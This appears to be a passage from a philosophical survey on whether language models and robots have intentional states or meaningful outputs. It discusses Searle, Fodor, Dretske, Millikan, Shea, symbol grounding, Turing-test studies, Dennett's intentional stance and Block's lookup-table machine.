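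A language model usually picks each word, or part of a word, using a version of the softmax rule and a pseudorandom number. The source of that number doesn't affect whether the model has intentions, though this way of picking words is sometimes given as a reason to deny that it chooses anything. Its training has normally finished before anyone uses it, so Kenton and colleagues would look for the agent in the training process. Within a conversation, though, the model can respond to news about the consequences of its advice, and a list of steps it has written can guide what it writes next, as a plan would. Experiments are needed to find out whether there are also plans inside the model. But such behaviour could show at most that the model has states with the right kind of effects. For GPT-4 to have intended that an ambulance come, one of its states would also have had to be about an ambulance.

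## Content from causes, information and functions

### A man in the robot's head

GPT-4 could have intended that an ambulance come only if one of its states was about an ambulance. Perhaps a state is about ambulances because ambulances cause it. Critics at Yale had a similar idea when they proposed putting a computer in a robot. Schank's program received only text, but hamburgers would affect the robot's computer through its camera, and the robot could pick them up.

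Searle points out that the robot reply already gives up strong AI, since it adds causal relations with the outside world to the program. He also imagines a man inside the robot who doesn't know that some of his symbols come from its camera and that others move its limbs. The camera only gives the man more symbols, so Searle concludes that the robot has no intentional states.

In a commentary printed with Searle's paper, the philosopher Jerry Fodor agreed that running a program isn't enough for meaning. But he thought Searle had shown only that one causal route from the world to the symbols, through a man in the robot's head, is the wrong kind. The route that connects our own brains with the things around us might be the right kind. Davidson's nervous climber shows why this objection is fair. The climber's desire made him let go by unnerving him, so he didn't let go intentionally, but it doesn't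 follow that desires never cause intentional actions.

Searle answered that no causal route would help. He argued that the man can't interpret a symbol as meaning egg foo yung, however it is connected with egg foo yung, unless he is aware of the connection, and that awareness is already an intentional state. This is true of the man, but Fodor wasn't trying to explain how anyone interprets a symbol. If a thought had meaning only when someone interpreted it, the interpretation would be another thought, which would need its own interpretation. So some states must be about things without an interpreter, and a causal theory has to specify which connections make them about those things.

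### The Chinese dictionary

In 1990 Stevan Harnad named this difficulty the symbol grounding problem. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) recounts his example of a learner who knows no language and has only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese. Each entry leads her only to more Chinese words, never to the things the words stand for.

Unlike Searle, Harnad asked how symbols could have meaning, not how a system could understand them, and he thought the problem had a solution. He proposed connecting some symbols to two kinds of sensory representation, one preserving the shapes of things and the other picking out the features that distinguish one category from another. Other symbols could then get their meanings from the connected ones. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the definition "a horse with stripes".

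Coelho Mollo and Millière object that this only connects one representation with another and doesn't explain what makes the sensory representation about horses. They distinguish "referential" grounding, which connects a representation with things in the world, from connections with sensory images, other words, a shared conversation or a store of facts. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that only referential grounding matters here but thinks the problem remains unsolved.

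To show that sensory connections aren't enough, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear, say and do. Engineers train a network on the recordings to predict the next few seconds of a person's experience. Its representation of the word "coconut" would have rich connections with sights, sounds and movements. But the network would have learned only from records of other people's contact with coconuts, so it would have had no more direct contact with them than a language model has. If this is right, whether a system has a camera doesn't settle whether its representations are about the world.

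### Information and error

Smoke carries information about fire, and the rings in a tree trunk carry information about the tree's age. They would do so even if nobody ever looked at them. In 1981 the philosopher Fred Dretske tried to build an account of content on this relation, which he defined using probability. A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is F only if

P(*s* is F | *r*) = 1

The probability must also be less than 1 without the signal, since otherwise the signal would add nothing.

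Suppose a frog has a detector in its visual system that makes it snap with its tongue. The detector fires when a fly goes past, but also sometimes when an experimenter throws a small lead pellet. Out of 100 firings, flies cause 90 and pellets cause 10. Then

P(fly | firing) = 90/100 = 0.9

P(fly or pellet | firing) = 100/100 = 1

By Dretske's condition, the firing carries the information that there is a fly *or a pellet*, not that there is a fly. If the firing also represents that there is a fly or a pellet, the frog makes no mistake when it snaps at a pellet. The same problem arose with Joan, whose thought about a cat turned out to mean "a cat or a small fox".

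If the probability of a fly given the signal is 1, the signal never occurs without a fly, so it can't be wrong. If the signal sometimes occurs without a fly, the probability is below 1, and the signal doesn't carry the information that a fly is present. A signal therefore can't be mistaken about the information it carries.

We could lower the required probability to 0.9. The detector would then qualify as representing flies, and firing at a pellet would be an error. But the firing also makes it at least 90 per cent likely that there is an insect nearby, or a small dark object, and the lower threshold doesn't let us choose among these. The 0.9 threshold would also exclude states that are usually wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that prey animals often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm harms them much less than a missed attack. Even if a rabbit's alarm is right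 only one time in ten, it still seems to be about predators.

Dretske suggested that a signal's meaning depends only on the period in which a creature learns to use it. If a teacher shows the creature only flies during that period, the signal comes to mean "fly", and a pellet that later triggers it causes an error. Fodor objected that a pellet would also have triggered the signal during learning if the teacher had presented one. So even then, the signal was connected to flies or pellets, not just flies.

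### Which causes depend on which

Fodor proposed that the right causes differ from the wrong ones in how they depend on each other. Roughly, a state means "cat" if

1. cats cause it;
2. anything else that causes it does so only because cats do;
3. cats would still cause it even if those other things didn't.

Fodor called this asymmetric dependence. It gives the right result in Joan's case. A small fox makes her think of cats only because it looks like a cat. If cats no longer made her think of cats, foxes wouldn't either. But if she learned to recognise foxes, cats would still make her think of cats. Her thought is therefore about cats, and she is wrong about the fox.

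The frog is a harder case for Fodor's account. If its eyesight improved enough to tell flies from pellets, flies would still make it snap, as the theory requires. But suppose all the flies turned white. The frog would ignore them and go on snapping at dark pellets, so the effect of the pellets doesn't depend on the effect of the flies. Both depend on the frog's tendency to snap at small, dark, moving things. On Fodor's account, the frog's state therefore means "small, dark, moving thing", and it is accurate when a pellet causes it. The frog could still make other mistakes, for example if a drug made the detector fire when nothing was there.

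That result isn't absurd, since a frog may have no way of thinking about flies as such. A more serious question is why one connection depends on another. If the connection between foxes and the word "cat" depends on the one between cats and that word because Joan means to apply "cat" only to cats, the account is circular. Fodor held that the dependence itself is enough for meaning, whatever explains it. His theory therefore doesn't require a system to have any particular history, but it also makes it hard to tell whether a complicated machine satisfies the three conditions.

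### What a state is for

A heart that has stopped beating still has the function of pumping blood. Teleosemantics uses this feature of functions to explain error. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, describes a frog that shoots its tongue at a speck of dirt. Natural selection gave the frog's eyes, brain and tongue the function of catching flies, so we can say the frog misrepresented the dirt as a fly.

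Having a function is not enough to give something content, since a heart has the function of pumping blood but isn't *about* blood. The philosopher Ruth Millikan adds that the state must perform its function by corresponding to the world in a certain way. A bee's dance helps other bees find nectar because its features correspond to the nectar's location. If the dancer gets the direction wrong, the dance still has its function, but the bees that follow it won't find nectar in the way their ancestors did.

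Millikan determines what a state is about by looking at the mechanisms that use it. In the frog, these are the tongue and the digestive system. Snapping when the detector fired helped the frog's ancestors survive only if there was food in front of them. The detector's firing therefore means roughly "food there now", and it is false when a lead pellet triggers it. It would have the same meaning even if most snaps missed, as long as the successful ones explain why frogs still have the detector.

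In a 1988 book Dretske offered his own version, in which learning is central. He imagined a bird that eats a poisonous monarch butterfly and vomits. From then on, a state in the bird's brain that responds to the butterfly's markings makes the bird avoid such butterflies. The state already indicated that kind of butterfly. Learning connected the state to the bird's movements *because* of what it indicated, and so gave it the function of indicating such butterflies. The frog's detector also has a function, but the frog inherited its wiring. Selection explains why there are frogs with such wiring, whereas learning explains why this bird's own state makes it turn away. Dretske thought that a state's content explains an individual's behaviour only through learning, so he reserved belief for creatures that learn.

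### Flies, food or small dark things

In the ponds where frogs evolved, nearly every small, dark, moving thing was a fly, and nearly every fly was food. A detector that helped frogs catch small, dark, moving things therefore also helped them catch flies and food. Fodor objected that natural selection can't favour one of these descriptions over the others. A frog's survival depends on how many flies it eats, but not on whether it represents them as flies, as food or as dark specks.

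Millikan's answer is that the frog's tongue and stomach need food, not specks. Karen Neander, another defender of teleosemantics, looks instead at the mechanism that produces the state. The visual system's job is to respond to small, dark, moving things, and it does that job even when an experimenter throws a pellet. So Millikan and Neander agree about the frog's history but disagree about whether the frog has made a mistake.

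Dretske illustrated the problem with bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In northern oceans, the magnets pull them towards magnetic north and so downwards, away from the surface oxygen that would kill them. If they are moved to the southern hemisphere, they swim up and die. We could say that the magnets misrepresent where the safe water is, or that they correctly represent magnetic north and the bacteria are unlucky. Dretske thought that nothing about such a simple organism would settle which description is right. A creature that can recognise the same thing in several ways, and learn new ones, is different. If it responds to the sight, smell and sound of a predator, and can learn further signs, its responses have the predator in common rather than any one sign.

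In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea developed a later account that starts with what a system reliably achieves in varied circumstances. He asks whether this achievement has been kept in place by evolution, by learning or by contributing to the system's own survival. A state's content comes from the correlation that most directly explains the achievement. The frog's detector correlates with both dark specks and food. The correlation with specks explains how frogs got fed only when we add that the specks were usually food, while the correlation with food in a certain place explains it directly. On this account, the frog's state means something like "there is a flying thing to eat over there".

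| Account | What the frog's state is about | Whether the frog is wrong about a pellet |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske's information condition | A fly or a pellet | No |
| Fodor's asymmetric dependence | A small, dark, moving thing | No |
| Millikan's teleosemantics | Food | Yes |
| Shea's account | A flying thing to eat, in a certain place | Yes |

The disagreement about the frog's detector is smaller than the one about the man in the room, whose symbols could be about a restaurant, a game of chess or the stock market. Causes and functions leave only a few closely related readings of the detector, and a frog's thoughts may not be precise enough to determine which is correct. The problem is more serious if we want to know exactly what a machine means.

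### Swampman

In 1987 Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy walks home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson held that it can't mean what he means by "house", because it never learned the word.

On Millikan's and Dretske's accounts, none of Swampman's states has a function or is about anything, because he has no evolutionary history and has learned nothing. Many people find this incredible, since he would give you correct directions to the station if you asked.

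Dretske defended this result by imagining that lightning had produced a copy of his old car. The copy has a needle where the original had its fuel gauge, but the needle doesn't move when someone fills the tank. Nobody made the needle to show the fuel level, so it isn't failing to do anything, even though we may want to call it broken. Swampman's brain may likewise contain a state that makes him say "The station is on the left", but if that state has no function, it can't be wrong.

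This shows only that Swampman's states lack one source of correctness. A defender of Fodor's account could say that they have another, because in Swampman, as in Joan, foxes would cause the state only because cats do. On Shea's account, Swampman has no contentful states when the lightning creates him, but he gets them soon afterwards, as he learns and his actions help keep him alive.

The disagreement matters for machines because engineers can copy them exactly. Suppose a computer fault happened to produce the same billions of numbers as a language model's training. On a historical account, the accidental model would have no content even if the trained one did. Engineers make an ordinary copy of the trained model because the original worked, so the copy continues the original's history and would have content if the original did.

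### The thermostat's engineer

Dretske agreed with Searle that adding machines don't really add, and that people use them to add. Dretske's account of learning explains why. Many thermostats contain a strip of two metals that bends as the room cools and eventually closes a switch, which turns on the furnace. The strip controls the furnace because an engineer knew its bending would indicate the temperature and put it there for that reason. So what the strip indicates explains the engineer's choice, not anything the thermostat has learned.

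The same reasoning applies to most artefacts, including handwritten programs, but not to a machine that establishes the connection itself, as the bird did. If a machine begins with many internal states, and learning makes one of them control its movements because of what that state indicates, no engineer has to know which state it is. Dretske thought such a machine could have states with content of their own.

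The people who decide what counts as success for a machine don't necessarily provide its content. Shepherds bred dogs for good herding, but they didn't assign meanings to states of the dogs' brains, and nobody concludes that a sheepdog's perception of a sheep gets its content from the shepherd. A trained machine may still lack original intentionality if that means intentionality that no other intentional phenomenon explains, since its trainers' purposes are part of the explanation. But that definition would also put the sheepdog's original intentionality in doubt, so it seems too strict for deciding whether content belongs to the system that has it.

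### Whether a language model's words mean anything

We can ask whether a language model's *sentences* mean anything without first deciding whether its internal states do. Searle never doubted that the squiggles in his room meant something in Chinese. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue as follows:

1. What someone produces has a literal meaning only if they have certain intentions.
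2. Language models don't have these intentions.
3. So what language models produce has no literal meaning.

They support the first premise with an example of an ambiguous word. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." It is actually a piece of sports equipment, as everyone else can see. Most people would say that Sita has said something false, even though the sentence is true on its other meaning, which her listeners find more natural. Her intention seems to determine which meaning her words have.

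Hattiangadi and Schoubye think the point applies to every word. "Boot" means footwear in Canada but can mean the luggage space of a car in Britain, and the same marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages. A speaker therefore has to connect her words with one set of conventions. She can do this without thinking about conventions, as long as she says "bat" because of her concept of the animal and not her concept of the equipment.

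They give several reasons for the second premise. Before a model processes a text, software divides it into numbered tokens, which are words or pieces of words chosen by frequency rather than meaning. "Bat" gets the same number whether the writer means the animal or the baseball bat. The same kind of network can also process brain scans or descriptions of proteins, and nothing in the numbers marks them as language. Finally, training corrects only the model's predictions of tokens. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that if a model has implicit beliefs, they are beliefs about which tokens follow which.

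The first of these reasons is weaker than it looks. Every "bat" starts out as the same list of numbers, or vector, but Grindrod explains that the transformer design that current models use then replaces each vector with one that depends on the surrounding words. The vector for "bat" in a sentence about caves can therefore become quite different from the one in a sentence about cricket. This gives a model something that could serve the same function as Sita's two concepts, although it doesn't show that either vector is about bats.

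Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people learn from language models. If an ant's trail in the sand happened to spell out a sentence, a passer-by would read it as though someone had written it. They call meaning that depends on such a pretence "ersatz", and think we give it to models' outputs because doing so is useful. For example, when a model answers a question about flying mammals by mentioning bats, we learn more if we take "bats" to mean the animals.

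### Words with a history

Grindrod rejects the first premise, using Millikan's account of language. On that account, people keep copying words because they are useful to both speakers and hearers. For instance, people keep making statements because statements often enough give hearers true beliefs. A word gets its function from this history, and keeps that function even when a particular use fails. Its meaning comes from the same history and doesn't require an accompanying mental state.

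The ant's trail has no such ancestry, because its resemblance to a sentence is a coincidence. A language model's words do have one, since people's past uses of "bat" shaped the training that leads the model to write it. Grindrod also considers a much simpler program that chooses each word by looking only at the one before. He says its words are not meaningful in the same way, because the program reflects too little of why people use them. This distinction is hard to draw sharply, since the simple program's words also come from human texts, and a parrot's come from human speech. Grindrod needs to say how much of a word's function must help explain why a speaker produces it.

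Grindrod reaches a similar conclusion using the work of Gareth Evans, who distinguished producers from consumers of a name. Aristotle's friends could meet him and add what they learned to the information people associated with his name. Everyone alive today is only a consumer of that name, but can still use it to talk about Aristotle. Grindrod suggests that language models are consumers of *every* name they use. Their words would have meaning, but only because other speakers keep them connected to the world.

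The philosopher Saul Kripke held that even a consumer must intend to use the name as others have. Otherwise, someone who hears about Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark would still be talking about the emperor. Grindrod replies, using a distinction drawn by Emma Borg, that speakers' intentions may be necessary to establish a convention, but someone may be able to follow it later without having such an intention each time.

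Hattiangadi and Schoubye's best reply is that words can be ambiguous. The word "bat" has two causal histories, and we still need to know which one a particular use belongs to. They raise the problem with the name "Muhammad", which millions of people share. If a model's use of the name refers to whoever caused most of the information associated with it in training, then a model that tells a customer called Muhammad his credit score may be referring to the boxer Muhammad Ali.

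A defender of Millikan can say that different earlier uses explain different outputs. If the model writes "bat" because of how people have used the word near "mammal" and "fly", its use belongs with those earlier uses. Grindrod also mentions Eliot Michaelson's proposal that what comes later in a conversation can help fix what a word referred to. These ideas may not settle what some sentences mean. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would then be right that nothing determines the meaning of those sentences, but it wouldn't follow that *all* of a model's sentences are meaningless.

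Hattiangadi and Schoubye have another argument that doesn't depend on ambiguity. A community could write exactly the same texts as English speakers but mean completely different things by them. A model trained on those texts would end up with the same weights and produce the same outputs, so they conclude that it can't be sensitive to what the words mean. But a photocopier would also make the same marks in both communities, and they accept that a photocopied book is meaningful because the copy preserves the meaning of the original. So their argument also needs the claim that a model's new sentences don't preserve the meanings of the words it learned. Anyone who thinks that meaning depends on history would expect two identical models with different histories to mean different things.

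### Whether training can ground a vector

A model's sentences about bats could have meaning even if nothing inside the model is about bats. Coelho Mollo and Millière returned to *The Vector Grounding Problem* in 2026 and stated two conditions for an internal state to be about something. First, the state must carry information about that thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes. Second, evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because carrying this information helped the system.

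They think that language models meet the first condition through the texts people write. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because others have talked and written about it. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) similarly suggests that if models refer to anything, they do so through stable numerical relations between words, which training forms from the traces that people's own references have left in language.

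The second condition is harder to meet. A model's initial training rewards it for predicting the next token, and whether a prediction is right depends only on the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely mainly on the training that usually follows. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several of the model's answers to the same question by how truthful, helpful and harmless they are. Engineers train a second model to predict these rankings and use its scores to adjust the original model. Internal states that help the model give true answers will tend to survive this process. The model then has a function that depends on how the world is, and it fails to perform that function when it says something false.

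Grindrod objects that models could already write impressively before this further training, called fine-tuning, and he finds it odd that a relatively marginal procedure should determine whether they have content. He adds that a model could learn to predict text in an artificial language whose words referred to nothing. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that fine-tuning has since become much more central to what models can do. A small change can also greatly alter what something is for, even if it barely affects what it can do.

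Learning to predict text might be enough, in some cases, to give a model states about the world. Natural selection favored frogs only according to how many of their offspring survived, but the frog's detector is about something frogs had to track to have offspring, not about the offspring themselves. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly suggest that for a model trained on records of board games, the best way to predict the next move may be to keep track of the pieces. Grindrod's artificial language contains nothing of this kind to track. His example shows that a model can learn to predict text without having states about the world, but it doesn't show that this happens when people wrote the text about things they had seen and done.

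The frog's other problem also arises here. If the people who rank answers share a false belief, the model will do better by repeating it. It is unclear whether training has given the model the function of saying what is true or what those people *think* is true, because the two nearly always coincided in training, as flies and dark specks did in the pond. Which function it has may depend on how carefully people checked the answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves raise the possibility that a model's states have "alien" contents that don't match any human concept.

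Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of their 2026 article, objected that people also adjust simple industrial controllers until they work well, and asked how training differs. Dretske's example of the engineer suggests part of an answer. Someone who tunes a controller usually knows what each part responds to and sets it accordingly, whereas training produces states that nobody chose. But if a controller found its own settings by trial and error, a historical account would imply that it has some very simple content.

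*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that it is. They point out that some neurons represent edges in a scene without understanding anything about edges. They think having states with content may be necessary for understanding but is probably not enough.

### Whose content it is

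In 1980 Searle wrote that the intentionality computers seem to have really belongs to their programmers and users. Dretske's information condition gives one reason to disagree, since a computer's states can carry information that nobody has noticed, but this information isn't yet content because it can't be false. On Fodor's account, a machine's states could have content of their own if their causes depended on one another in the right way, regardless of who built the machine or why. Teleosemantics implies that Searle is right about machines whose functions come entirely from their designers' intentions, but wrong about machines whose states acquired functions through learning. Shea's account largely agrees, though it also allows states to gain functions when the machine's own activity helps keep it going.

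The thermostat's strip carries information about the temperature as long as it works properly. By Fodor's test, its state is about warmth at the strip, because a nearby candle has the same effect as a warm room and neither effect depends on the other. The candle therefore doesn't make the thermostat mistaken about the room. On Dretske's view, an engineer gives the thermostat its function, and Searle is right that its content is derived. Shea's account leads to much the same conclusion for an ordinary thermostat, which neither learns nor keeps itself going.

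A dog has states with content on any of the accounts that allow for error. It evolved, and it learns, for example, that the rattle of a lead means a walk. There is less doubt about what its states represent than there is with the frog, because the dog can recognise its dinner by sight, smell or the sound of a tin opening. None of this requires the dog to have a language or an interpreter.

The sentences the Chinese room produces may well mean something, since its programmers took the words and the ways of using them from speakers of Chinese. The rules and stored symbols get their functions from the same programmers, so their content is derived on Dretske's account, and Shea's account gives no reason to think otherwise. Fodor's account would require hamburgers to have the right effect on the symbol for hamburgers, and nothing in the room responds to hamburgers. The man in the room has thoughts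 of his own, but they are about the symbols as shapes.

Whether a robot's states have content of their own depends on how it came to work as it does. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss SayCan, which uses a language model to turn a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot to carry out. The robot's successes and failures didn't train the language model, so the robot's body adds nothing to what the model's states are about. By contrast, Felix Hill and colleagues trained an agent in a virtual world to learn the name of an unfamiliar object, such as "dax", and then pick up the object on request, with rewards that depended on whether it picked up the right one. More recent robots learn from images, language and their own movements together, which makes them even better candidates for having content of their own.

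If such a robot's states got their content from training, replacing its computer with Searle's man wouldn't obviously remove that content. Whether or not he knew it, he would be working through numbers that training had selected because they helped the robot find cups. This gives some support to Fodor's complaint about the wrong causal link. For teleosemantics, the problem with the original example is that nothing has given the symbols the man handles a function of their own, not that a man is part of the causal chain.

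A bare language model has no camera, but its connection with the world through human writing may be enough for its states to carry information about things. On Fodor's account, whether those states have content remains open until someone can show which of their causal links to things depend on which others. On the historical accounts, a model that has learned only to predict text is a doubtful candidate for content of its own, and a model whose training also rewarded true answers is a better one. A vector could still be about bats in a model that understood nothing about them, just as a neuron can represent an edge without understanding it. Understanding would also depend on what the rest of the model could do with that vector.

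## Behaviour and internal organisation as criteria

### The imitation game

A state about bats contributes to understanding only if the system can use it, for example to answer a question about bats or to notice that someone has confused them with birds. We normally test whether a person can do this by talking to her. Turing proposed testing machines in much the same way in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He began with a game in which a man and a woman, both out of sight, send typed answers to an interrogator. The man tries to pass for the woman, while she tries to help the interrogator tell them apart. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

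Turing meant the imitation game to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too meaningless to discuss, and not to define thinking. He admitted that a machine might think so differently from us that it would lose the game. Failing therefore proves little, even if passing proves a lot. Turing predicted that by about the year 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) points out that this was a forecast, not the pass mark.

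In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that if the only way to know that a machine thinks is to *be* the machine, nobody can know that other people think either. Instead of arguing about this, we usually keep to "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He also suspected that Jefferson would change his mind if the machine could defend its sonnet in an oral examination. Turing imagined an examiner asking why a poem compares someone to a summer's day rather than a spring day. The machine answers that "a spring day" wouldn't scan. The examiner points out that "a winter's day" would, and the machine says that nobody wants to be compared to one. Teachers use such examinations to find out whether a student has understood something or learnt it by rote.

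The other minds reply, which critics at Yale put to Searle, makes a similar point about a computer that behaves as well as a Chinese speaker. Searle answered that his question was what understanding is, not how we detect it, and that the study of the mind assumes minds are real and knowable, just as physics assumes physical objects are. That assumption is reasonable, but it doesn't tell us which things have minds. Anyone who accepts good conversation as evidence of understanding in people needs a reason to reject it in machines. Searle's reason is that a program could produce the conversation without any understanding, so his answer depends on whether his Chinese room argument succeeds.

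### Machines that pass

Machines have now passed the Turing test in its usual modern form. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had interrogators exchange messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then decide which was the person. They recruited 126 students in San Diego and 158 paid online participants, who played about a thousand games. In some games, the researchers instructed the language model to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. In others, they told it only to convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it some background about the game and recent news. They also included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple handwritten rules, to check that interrogators could spot a weak opponent.

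The table gives the percentage of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human. Random guessing would produce 50 per cent.

| Machine | Students, 5 minutes | Online participants, 5 minutes | Online participants, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59 |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | – |
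| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26 | 47 | – |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | – |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 17 |

The last column comes from a later study with 205 new participants, which Jones and Bergen ran to check whether five minutes had been too short. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Extending the conversations to 15 minutes didn't help interrogators pick out the person, although they still recognised ELIZA.

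Other researchers have since made the game harder. Wellyanto and colleagues built a system to imitate one of their own team, using ten years of that person's private messages. Friends and colleagues, acting as interrogators, chose the system in 7 of 10 rounds against a friend attempting the same imitation, but chose the real person in 13 of 20 rounds against the system. With so few rounds, either result could be chance. Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, put 17 people and 19 language models into group chats of four, and asked everyone, including the models, to identify the humans after three minutes. Participants still sometimes mistook models for people.

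These results are poor evidence of how much a machine understands. GPT-4.5 won 73 per cent of its games with the persona and 36 per cent without it, but instructions to use slang are unlikely to have doubled its understanding. Only 12 per cent of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Interrogators more often made small talk, and explained their choices by a witness's style or the flow of the conversation. Some judged ELIZA to be human because they didn't expect an AI to be so rude. Interrogators were also more accurate than usual when they judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures how humanlike a witness seems, which in 1950 may have looked more like a test of intelligence than it does now.

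A different interrogator could learn more. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) distinguishes "credulous" judges, who have an ordinary conversation and notice nothing odd, from "incredulous" experts, who probe for particular weaknesses. In his view, Turing's game was a way to judge whether to treat something as intelligent, and how we treat language models matters more than what intelligence really is. That may be true for many practical decisions, but accepting this view means giving up the search for a criterion.

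### Predicting a system by its beliefs

Daniel Dennett's account of belief also starts from behaviour, but doesn't require a machine to pass for a person. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he examined systems whose behaviour we can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs to them. He called this the intentional stance. Someone playing chess against a computer could in theory predict its next move from the physics of its circuits (the physical stance), or from its program and the assumption that it is working properly (the design stance). In practice she assumes that it wants to win and can see that her queen is undefended, so she moves the queen.

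In *True Believers*, Dennett describes two opposing views of belief. On the first, whether someone has a belief is like whether he has a virus, an internal matter about which observers can only make educated guesses. On the second, it is more like whether he has style or talent, which depends partly on who is judging. Dennett tries to combine the two views, holding that there are objective facts about belief but that we can discover them only by using the intentional stance.

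Searle's demand that the mental be intrinsic to a system seems to rule out explaining its intentionality by the stance people take towards it, because taking a stance is something an observer does. A stance is also an intentional state, so an account that explained all intentionality by people's stances would be circular. Dennett replies with a story about Martians who can predict every movement of our bodies from physics alone. They don't need to think of us as believers, so our beliefs might seem to exist only for less intelligent observers. According to *The intentional stance*, however, the Martians would be missing real patterns in our behaviour. For instance, they could predict exactly how a stockbroker will move her fingers to order shares without seeing that she could have placed the same order by telephone, by letter or in countless other ways.

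For Dennett, a pattern in data is real if the data can be described more briefly than by copying it out, whether or not anyone has thought of the shorter description. Suppose a row of 1,000 zeros and ones alternates perfectly except in ten places. Copying it out takes 1,000 binary digits. A shorter description is "alternate 0 and 1" followed by a list of the exceptions. Each position takes about 10 binary digits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so the list takes about 100 digits, plus the short rule. Likewise, ascribing a few beliefs and desires to the stockbroker summarises much of her behaviour, even if she sometimes acts irrationally.

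This answers the charge of circularity, since the pattern doesn't need an observer. It also explains why a belief might be real even if no surgeon could find it in the brain. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett compares beliefs with centres of gravity, which have no parts or colour but which engineers need to predict whether a bus will tip over. He contrasts these with the centre of the smallest sphere that would contain every sock he has ever lost, which is just as well defined but of no use to anyone.

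The London Review of Books' *Dennett's Ark* notes that Dennett sometimes extends the intentional stance even to a thermostat. His own standard gives little reason to do so, because talk of beliefs captures nothing that a simpler description of the mechanism misses. If we say that the thermostat believes the room is too cold, we can predict that it will turn on the heat. But we can predict this equally well by saying that a metal strip bends in the cold and closes a switch, which also lets us predict what will happen if someone holds a candle next to it. Dennett doesn't think there is a sharp line, however. If engineers kept adding sensors, fuels and ways to heat the room, describing each mechanism would become more laborious, and saying what the system was trying to do would become more useful.

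Searle could accept that patterns in a system's behaviour are objective but deny that they amount to beliefs. Such patterns might have more than one kind of cause, and some of these causes might involve no thinking.

### A table of every conversation

In 1981 Ned Block described an imaginary machine that converses by looking up its replies. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When a judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and sends the next line. It does nothing else, however subtle its remarks appear. Block concluded that the machine has no intelligence and that its answers display only the intelligence of its programmers.

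The table would have to be enormous. Suppose that a conversation is 1,000 tokens long and that there are 50,000 possible tokens. The number of possible conversations is

50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10^(1,000 × log₁₀ 50,000) ≈ 10^(1,000 × 4.699) = 10⁴⁶⁹⁹

The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most of these sequences are gibberish, but leaving them out wouldn't shrink the table enough. If the judge writes only half of the tokens and has just two sensible choices for each, the judge could still say 2⁵⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰, different things. No physical system could store an answer to each.

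Defenders of a purely behavioural criterion still have to answer the example, even though the machine would need too many atoms to be built, because a criterion is supposed to state what understanding consists in. The table would have given a suitable answer to any other question of the permitted length, unlike Searle's wall, which matches a program only on one particular run, or a recording, which plays the same sounds whatever we ask. So even a complete set of dispositions to give good answers doesn't *constitute* understanding, unless we accept that looking up a line written by someone else is enough.

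In practice, the same calculation makes good behaviour more informative. LLaMa-3.1, one of the models that passed the Turing test, has about 405 billion (4 × 10¹¹) parameters. That is too few to store a reply for every possible conversation, so the model must work out many of its replies by methods that apply to more than one case. The more varied and unfamiliar the questions a machine can answer, the stronger the evidence that it has such methods. Five minutes of small talk is weak evidence, because a machine could store many of the usual exchanges.

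### What the rulebook must contain

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, applies this reasoning to the Chinese room. A Chinese speaker might ask the room to multiply any two numbers. A finite rulebook can't list the answers for infinitely many pairs of numbers, so it must contain general rules, such as how to carry digits. Choi concludes that the intelligence is in the rulebook. Its writers had to understand arithmetic, but the finished book provides answers to problems they never considered.

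Choi's conclusion doesn't depend on a Turing test having infinitely many possible questions. The number is finite, since a judge can type only so much in five minutes. But there are about 10¹⁰⁰ pairs of numbers with up to fifty digits, and a judge could easily fit any one of these pairs into a single message.

Choi turns the difference between storing answers and working them out into a measure called intelligence density:

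I = log N / C

N is the number of independent outputs the system can produce, where no output helps to predict another. C is the length of a complete description of the system. A multiplication table for single digits has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, so C is 700 and I is log₂ 100 / 700, or about 0.01. A table for numbers up to 100 has 10,000 entries. Even at 7 bits each, C would be 70,000 and I would fall to about 0.0002. The description of a general method for multiplication, however, stays the same length as the number of problems it can solve grows, so I increases without limit. Choi says that such a system *knows* its domain, and that the table has only memorised it.

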